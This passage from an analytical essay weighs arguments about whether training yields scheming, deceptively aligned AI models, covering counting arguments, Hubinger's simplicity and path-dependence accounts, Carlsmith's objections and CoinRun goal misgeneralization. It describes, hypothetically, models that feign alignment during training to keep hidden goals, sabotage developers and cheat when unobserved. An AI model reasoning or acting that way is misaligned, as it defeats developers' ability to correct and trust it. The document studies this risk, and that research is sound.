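Counting weight settings has one clear advantage over counting goals. Developers draw the starting weights at random from a known distribution, so the argument can use that distribution's probabilities without any principle of indifference. But these are probabilities for untrained networks, which have almost no chance of being schemers. To reach a conclusion about trained networks, the repaired counting argument also needs an account of how training turns the starting distribution into a distribution over trained models. The Bayesian idealisation is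 one such account, in which training discards the weight settings that fit the data badly and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest.

### Combining the count, the prior and the optimizer

For schemers and models with the intended goal that fit the training data equally well, one can write the odds of getting a schemer as

odds = N × 2^(−b) × d

N is the number of schemer goals for each intended goal. A schemer takes b more bits to specify than a model with the intended goal, and each bit halves a model's share of the prior. The optimizer favours schemers by a factor of d beyond their share of the posterior. In the equation by Scherlis and Belrose, N and b together give the ratio of volumes, and d is the ratio of densities. All the numbers in the table are invented.

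| Schemer goals per intended goal | Extra bits per schemer | Optimizer's effect on schemers | Odds of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | None | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | None | About even |
| 1,000 | 20 | None | 0.001 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10,000 times more likely | 9.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 times less likely | 0.0001 to 1 |

The strict counting argument uses only the first row. With 20 extra bits per schemer, a schemer would be very unlikely under the Bayesian idealisation, but an optimizer that favours schemers by a factor of 10,000 would raise the probability to about 90%. In the last row, the idealisation gives roughly even odds of a schemer, which is a false alarm because the optimizer makes schemers rare.

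The number of schemer goals doesn't determine the odds of scheming unless we also know how many bits each goal takes to specify. Suppose someone divides every schemer goal into 1,024 variants by distinguishing, say, paperclips of different sizes. Each intended goal then has 1,024,000 schemer goals to compete with instead of 1,000. If the variants share the original goal's volume equally, each takes 30 extra bits to specify instead of 20, and the odds of a schemer goal against the intended one stay at 0.001 to 1.

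The number of extra bits a schemer needs also depends on which abilities the model is assumed to have already. A small network might need a great many bits to plan years ahead and deceive its developers. But the argument is about highly capable models, which may need to plan and to understand their own training anyway. If a schemer then needs only five more bits than an honest model, the odds in the example without an optimizer effect rise to about 31 to 1.

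Nobody has measured b or d for goals, and the measurements would have to be very precise. With 1,000 goals and no optimizer effect, an extra penalty of 11.6 bits gives Carlsmith's estimate of 25%, and 20 bits gives Belrose and Pope's 0.1%. The two estimates apply to somewhat different conditions, but they are only 8.4 bits apart. By comparison, the prior probabilities of functions in the network with seven yes-or-no inputs spanned 39 orders of magnitude, or about 130 bits.

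Volume estimates for larger networks are far too imprecise to detect a difference of 20 bits. The estimate for the small language model Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, so 20 bits would be one part in 60 million. To estimate d, researchers would need to train many models, identify the schemers among them, and compare their frequency with their probability under the posterior. The first counts of this kind used classifiers whose functions could be identified from a list of labels, but schemers can't be identified that way.

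### Same behaviour in training, different behaviour later

Even if all these objections are correct, models that behave identically in training can still behave differently in new situations. This part of the argument does not depend on how many such models there are or on how SGD chooses between them.

It also holds for someone who thinks that goals are only a way of describing behaviour. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. If the small black dots in the air are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at flies and one that aims at black dots catch the same food, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope respond that there may be no fact about what the frog aims at. They say that evolution and SGD only need to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. But training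 tests behaviour only in the situations it includes. If someone releases black plastic pellets, we can ask whether the frog will snap at them without first deciding what it aims at. Belrose and Pope call it an open question which learned patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

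An agent can also pick up the coin by accident on its way to the end. In a later experiment with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so the result is weak evidence that it partly learned the intended goal.

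Varying the coin's position in training largely solved the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared. One would not have predicted this from a naive count of policies, since many fit the training levels just as well but ignore the coin outside the rightmost fifth. Training produced the more general rule, as it did with addition.

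The experiments show that a capable agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues deliberately designed the training levels so that two goals coincided, and the agent failed less often as they made those levels more varied. One cannot use the failure rate in such a game to estimate d for a language model, or the share of real training tasks that leave the goal dangerously ambiguous.

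The agent was not scheming either. It had no understanding of its training, and its mistake was obvious as soon as someone moved the coin. The example therefore gives limited reason for alarm about scheming or for confidence that varied levels would prevent it. Varied levels work against an agent that simply heads for the wall, because it misses coins and loses reward. A schemer that wanted to reach the wall would collect the coin wherever it was while it thought it was in training, so varied levels would not expose it. Carlsmith points out that a model has to understand its situation before it can do this. Until then, its long-term goals make it lose reward whenever they conflict with the task, so intensive training on varied and adversarial cases may be most useful early on.

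## Simplicity and path-dependence arguments for deceptive alignment

Counting possible schemers is of little use without knowing how training selects among models that behave alike. Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives two accounts of this, because he was unsure which one fits real training. If path dependence is low, similar training runs end at essentially the same simple solution, whatever they learned early on. If it is high, the final model depends on what it learned first, so predicting the outcome requires following training step by step. Hubinger concludes that training favours deceptive models in both cases.

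Both accounts assume that training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In CoinRun, for instance, the developers would have moved the coin around until running to the wall no longer worked. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would still get perfect scores:

| Kind of model | Why it does well in training | What its goal has to specify |
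|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It wants exactly what the developers want | The whole training objective |
| Corrigibly aligned | It wants to find out what the developers want and do it | Where to look for what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | It wants something else and plays along to protect that goal | Any simple long-term goal |

### How long a goal takes to write down

For low path dependence, Hubinger splits a model into its knowledge of the world, a planner and a goal. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and an equally good planner, so only the length of the goal differs. An internally aligned model has to contain the developers' entire objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer to it, such as "whatever this person asks for". A deceptive model needs only a short goal, such as "gold coins, for ever", which stays the same length however complicated the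 developers' objective is. If that objective is complicated enough, the deceptive model is the simplest.

Suppose the three goals take 1,000, 100 and 20 bits, with 100 for the corrigible model and 20 for the deceptive one. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability and all three fit the data equally well, the deceptive model is 2^80, or about 10^24, times as probable as the corrigible one. Moving from a difference in length to a forecast of what training will produce relies on the Bayesian idealisation. Without it, the comparison of lengths may still be correct, but it doesn't support any such forecast.

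Low path dependence differs slightly from the Bayesian idealisation. In the example of red circles and blue squares, an exact posterior sampler would return the colour rule in three runs out of four on average, and the shape rule in the rest. The runs would differ even though nothing early in training influenced the result. The two ideas coincide only when one solution has nearly all the posterior probability, as the deceptive model does with these invented numbers.

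In a comment on the talk, the machine-learning researcher Kirk objects that a deceptive model may not be simpler than an aligned one. A deceptive model must know the full training objective to fake an interest in it, so its knowledge of the world already contains a description of the objective and some way for the planner to refer to it. An aligned model with the same knowledge could use that reference as its goal, without storing the objective a second time.

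This removes most of the deceptive model's advantage in simplicity, but perhaps not all of it. Hubinger's corrigible model refers to human values instead of storing them, and he argues that the reference is hard to get right. It could pick out the words of the person in the chair, the head of the company or the contents of a computer's memory, and these differ in some situations. A deceptive model does not need to store the right choice, because it can work out from its own goal whom it has to please. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the length of the reference, which is probably far shorter than a full description of human values.

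### Fifty bits

Carlsmith distinguishes several things that people call simplicity. Hubinger mostly means the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and that length depends on the language. Another measure is the number of parameters that the network uses for the algorithm. Some people also call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability, so that "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". In that last sense, the claim that training favours simple models is trivially true.

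Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. A schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway, so a simpler goal can save only on the parameters used to point to a concept. A 50-bit label can pick out any of 2^50 concepts. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal saves about 50 parameters compared with a model whose goal has a label of average length.

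Carlsmith considers such savings very small, and they are if simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, since nobody would expect 50 parameters in a trillion to affect the reward. Under the Bayesian idealisation, however, a saving of 50 bits gives odds of 2^50, or about 10^15 to one, in favour of the deceptive model. Someone who takes the idealisation for granted could therefore conclude from a trivial difference that deception is nearly certain.

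The idealisation can just as easily produce false reassurance. If the machinery for scheming took 60 extra bits to specify, the odds would become about 1,000 to one against the deceptive model. A tiny drop in performance would also matter. Fifty bits correspond to a difference of about 35 in total loss, so a deceptive model would lose its whole advantage if its loss were higher by 1 on 35 out of a billion training examples. Hubinger's assumption that all three kinds of model perform perfectly hides this sensitivity.

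Hubinger says that alignment is some unknown number of bits "underwater", meaning that training favours deceptive models by that much. A deficit of 10 bits would be manageable, since it corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to one, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how developers train models. These figures make sense if a training method gives each kind of model a fairly stable probability. A developer can't tell from them alone which change to the data or the optimizer would supply the missing bits.

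### Simple outputs and simple goals

The best evidence that random networks favour simple functions comes from the experiments with seven yes-or-no inputs, which measured simplicity by how far a compression algorithm could shorten a function's outputs. That is a poor measure of the simplicity that Hubinger's argument needs. A short program can compute the binary digits of π, yet an ordinary compression algorithm cannot shorten them. A deceptive model is supposed to be simple in the way π is, with a short goal and a lot of computation that turns that goal into good behaviour.

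Training can also fail to find a rule that a short program can express, as it did in the longer parity tasks that Zhang and Liu studied. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find a rule, although these results don't show that goals are as hard to learn as parity.

Estimates of weight volume are closer to the prior in the argument, because they don't require choosing a programming language. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has applied them to networks with random weights, which have no goals to compare. Comparing the volumes of an honest and a deceptive model would first require building the two with equal abilities.

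Even Hubinger's opening example, in which networks choose colour over shape, may have less to do with simplicity than it seems. A comment published with the talk attributes a related preference, for texture over shape, to the way researchers crop training images. Small random crops keep an object's texture but cut up its outline. According to the comment, networks that see more of each image learn to use shape. Hubinger replied that the data and the inductive bias both matter, which is correct, but it means that we can't infer the bias from the result alone.

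The assumption that all the models share the same knowledge is also doubtful. *Using Inductive Bias to Probe for World Models* (Vafa, 2025) tested it indirectly by adapting pretrained models to artificial datasets generated from known rules and measuring whether the models extrapolated according to those rules. Some models excelled at their original task but showed no tendency to extrapolate this way. If equally good models can differ this much in what they have learned about the world, those differences could easily outweigh 50 bits in the goal.

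Another reason to doubt that a bias towards simplicity extends to goals is that goals, unlike beliefs, can't be true or false. Hubinger suggests that simple models generalise well because the real world follows simple patterns. Carlsmith points out that this explains a preference for simple beliefs but not for simple goals. A network that prefers a straight line through some data points has probably found the real pattern, but there is no fact for a goal of collecting paperclips to match.

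Carlsmith also points out an odd prediction that if training selects strongly for simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. That might be to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. In most accounts of scheming, the goal is instead a distorted version of something that training rewarded, such as collecting gold for ever. The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level fits that pattern. The simplicity argument could account for such goals if whatever is prominent in training becomes simple for the model to pursue, but the developers' intended goal is prominent too, so it would get the same advantage.

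A strong bias towards simplicity would also weaken a schemer's motive. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones even when the model scores perfectly, most schemers would lose their goals anyway and gain nothing by playing along. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's answer that a model might still play along because its goal could be the one the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith doubts this, because a model that can tell its goal is not the simplest would know that training will replace it.

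### The cost of extra reasoning

A preference for fast computation would count against deceptive models, because scheming takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith adds that scheming takes even more reasoning if the model secretly sabotages its developers' work before it tries to escape.

Carlsmith compares this extra computation with the parameters saved by a simpler goal. If a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, the decision uses 0.1% of the available computation. Even on the generous estimate of a million parameters for a concept, a simpler goal saves only 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore guesses that speed outweighs simplicity, but warns that the calculation is rough. A model might reason about its situation in parallel with the task, or store its decision to avoid repeating the reasoning.

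The two percentages do not convert into odds. In a network of fixed size, every input takes the same amount of computation whatever the weights are, so a posterior over weights contains no separate reward for speed. Extra reasoning lowers a model's posterior probability if it raises the loss or requires more precisely set weights. It could do either, which might reverse the Bayesian comparison, but no one has measured how large these effects of deception are in a capable model. Carlsmith thinks the simplicity and speed differences could both be negligible compared with the effects of choices such as when to stop training or how much space a model gets to write out its reasoning.

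Hubinger accepts that deceptive models are slower but doubts that developers can exploit this. He cites double descent, in which test loss gets worse and then improves again as networks grow. On a translation task, the smallest models that could fit the training data had the worst test loss, so Hubinger infers that a strong preference for speed would make models uncompetitive. But smaller networks have fewer parameters as well as less computation, and the experiment does not separate the two, which weakens the inference. Developers could also discourage unnecessary reasoning through time pressure instead of smaller networks, and Carlsmith notes that even a modest preference for speed may be enough if deceptive models have only a tiny simplicity advantage.

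### The order in which a model learns

Hubinger's second account starts with a model that has learned proxy goals, such as moving to the right in CoinRun. What happens next depends on whether the model perfects its proxies before it understands that it is in training. The account does not use a prior over finished models.

If training perfects a model's goals before the model understands its situation, the model becomes internally aligned, and deception would bring no further reward. Hubinger considers this order unlikely for a complicated objective. Each correction to a proxy goal helps less than the one before, while better knowledge of the world keeps improving performance on many tasks. Training should therefore improve the model's goals and knowledge together, and the model will probably understand its situation while its goals are still flawed.

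At that point the model knows more about what the developers want than its goals make use of. Training could close this gap by making the model aim for whatever the developers want. Hubinger expects this to take many small corrections. He compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it saw. That is usually its mother, but the duckling needs a better rule for every exception. Training could instead make the model pursue its flawed goal over the long term. A model that wants gold coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so it immediately performs as well as its understanding allows. Its original goal then no longer affects its score, so training puts little pressure on that goal to change.

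This story doesn't rely on a posterior, so evidence that SGD is a poor Bayesian sampler does not weaken it. It depends on what small changes to the weights can do. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, objects that gradient descent can find even the nearest goal that earns full reward only if small steps towards it already improve the reward. Making a goal slightly more long-term may not improve the reward.

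An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose that by giving up one coin now, a model can collect 1,000 coins after 1,000 more episodes, and that it values each episode γ times as much as the one before. Playing along is worthwhile only if

1,000 × γ^1,000 > 1

which requires γ to be above 0.993. A model that cares only about the current episode has a γ of 0. Raising γ to 0.5 or 0.9 gives it no reason to play along, so over nearly the whole range there is no gain in reward for the gradient to follow. A longer horizon might even distract it from the current task and lower the reward.

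This is a serious problem for the step from "gold coins now" to "gold coins for ever", but Carlsmith does not regard it as decisive. Networks have so many weights that a gradual route might exist even if it is hard to imagine one. A model could also acquire a long-term goal for some unrelated reason, and begin to scheme once it understood its situation. In that case training would not need to find the benefits of scheming in advance.

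Carlsmith also questions whether the deceptive goal is the nearest one. If a model has learned to collect round gold objects, narrowing this goal to gold coins may be as small a change as extending it to all future time. Real models also may not have a goal that training can replace. If their behaviour comes from a collection of habits suited to short tasks, adjusting those habits is probably easier than redirecting them all towards a distant goal. However, many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, so one of them might be close. To settle this, researchers would need to study how goals change inside models during training, which they can't learn from posterior samples or average accuracy.

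### A path-based case for a probability below 1%

The order in which a model learns things can also be a reason to think deceptive alignment is unlikely. On one such argument, it is less than 1% likely if developers build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, by pretraining a model on text and then fine-tuning it with human feedback on varied tasks. A deceptive model must pursue goals, care about what happens after the current episode, understand what the developers want and know that it is in training. On this argument, these properties are unlikely to develop in an order that leads to deception.

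Pretraining teaches a model what it means to follow instructions or behave ethically, but gives it little reason to pursue long-term goals, because the loss on each word does not reward predicting worse now to predict better later. When fine-tuning begins to shape the model's goals, the model already has the right concepts, and directing its goals at them is easier than building a separate proxy. If the model's concept of ethics is somewhat wrong, it cannot yet deceive anyone about the difference, because it believes that its concept is what the developers want. Training examples that expose the mistake will correct it.

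The argument also relies on how gradients work. Suppose the extra reward from deception is a × h, where a measures the model's awareness of being in training and h measures how far its goals reach into the future. If both are zero, increasing either one alone adds no reward, so the gradient of this reward is zero and gradient descent won't use it to increase either. But awareness can be useful for other reasons. Hubinger points out that a model has to know a lot about machine learning to predict text about it, and about its own situation to act effectively in the world. Once a is above zero, the formula rewards a longer horizon, although the threshold in the coin example could still prevent the horizon from growing.

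Two other steps in the argument need more evidence. A model may have separate concepts for what its developers intend and what human raters approve of. If fine-tuning makes approval its goal, it can represent the difference between that goal and the intended one, and the argument that it cannot yet deceive anyone no longer applies. Such a model would still need a long-term goal to be a schemer, but developers may provide one by training models on long projects. Carlsmith notes that even ordinary harmlessness training can instill concern for the distant future, for example by teaching a model to refuse to help build a bomb that would go off decades later.

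Pretraining might also leave developers less time to correct a model's goals than the argument requires. Carlsmith expects that a capable pretrained model will already have most of the knowledge it needs to recognise its situation, so the period before it could hide its goals may be short. Pretraining plausibly makes deception less likely, and Hubinger partly agrees. In the discussion of the talk, he put the chance of deceptive models at about 80% if reinforcement learning in complex environments is the first route to transformative AI, and about 30% if language modelling is, though he asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. The 1% figure deserves the same caution, since nobody has measured how likely each order of learning is.

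A defender of the Bayesian idealisation can't use this reassuring argument, because the order of learning has no effect on a posterior. They would also have to reject Hubinger's path to deception for the same reason.

### Seeds, settings and the order of data

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) breaks the question of which account is right into eight narrower ones. These include whether repeated runs differ, whether small changes to the setup matter, whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and whether the internal mechanisms a network learns early survive. The post suggests, without proof, that the answers tend to go together, and it takes no firm position on path dependence overall. It is useful to separate the questions because the evidence points in different directions.

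As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites repeated fine-tuning of the language model BERT on the same data, after which some copies generalised alike and others very differently. He also mentions that reinforcement learning often succeeds with one random seed and fails with another. Neither result by itself counts against the claim that training samples from a Bayesian posterior, since posterior samples can differ too. Testing that claim would require comparing how often each outcome occurs with its posterior probability.

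For low path dependence, he cites grokking, because the networks end up with the exact rule however long they memorised first. In the discussion, however, he agrees that this depended on weight decay, so the result was sensitive to a training setting even if early training mattered little. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, compares grokking with steady learning on three tasks, including modular addition and MNIST. If its title is a fair summary, the way a network learns can change how it stores features without changing which features it learns. That would favour low path dependence for features, but would be less encouraging for anyone hoping to find a goal by inspecting the weights.

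Experiments with optimizers are similarly mixed. SGD and Muon can fit the same data while relying on different features, which shows that the choice of optimizer matters, but each optimizer might still give the same result on every run. The proposed explanation, that only SGD learns the strongest patterns first, suggests that the order of learning can matter. By contrast, changing the step-size schedule when fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice made no meaningful difference to the model's behaviour at equal loss. Path dependence probably varies between training processes, as Hubinger accepts in the comments on the 2022 post. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) still describes inductive biases as "poorly understood".

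Early intervention could still work even if every training run so far had produced the same kind of model. Suppose only one random start in 10^15 leads to an honest model. A developer would then need about 50 bits of influence to get an honest model, and a simple change, such as penalising large weights for the first 100 steps, might provide that much. Repeating the original recipe a million times would almost certainly produce no honest models, so it would not show whether such a change could work.

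Changing the order of the training data would be a more direct test, because order should matter under both path-based arguments but not for an exact Bayesian learner. Researchers could train two groups of models on the same fixed examples, putting honesty training before the long-term tasks for one group and after them for the other. Both groups would need to finish on the same mixture of examples to limit the effects of forgetting. If the groups then differed in how often they cheated when they seemed unobserved, a comparison of goal lengths could not explain the difference.
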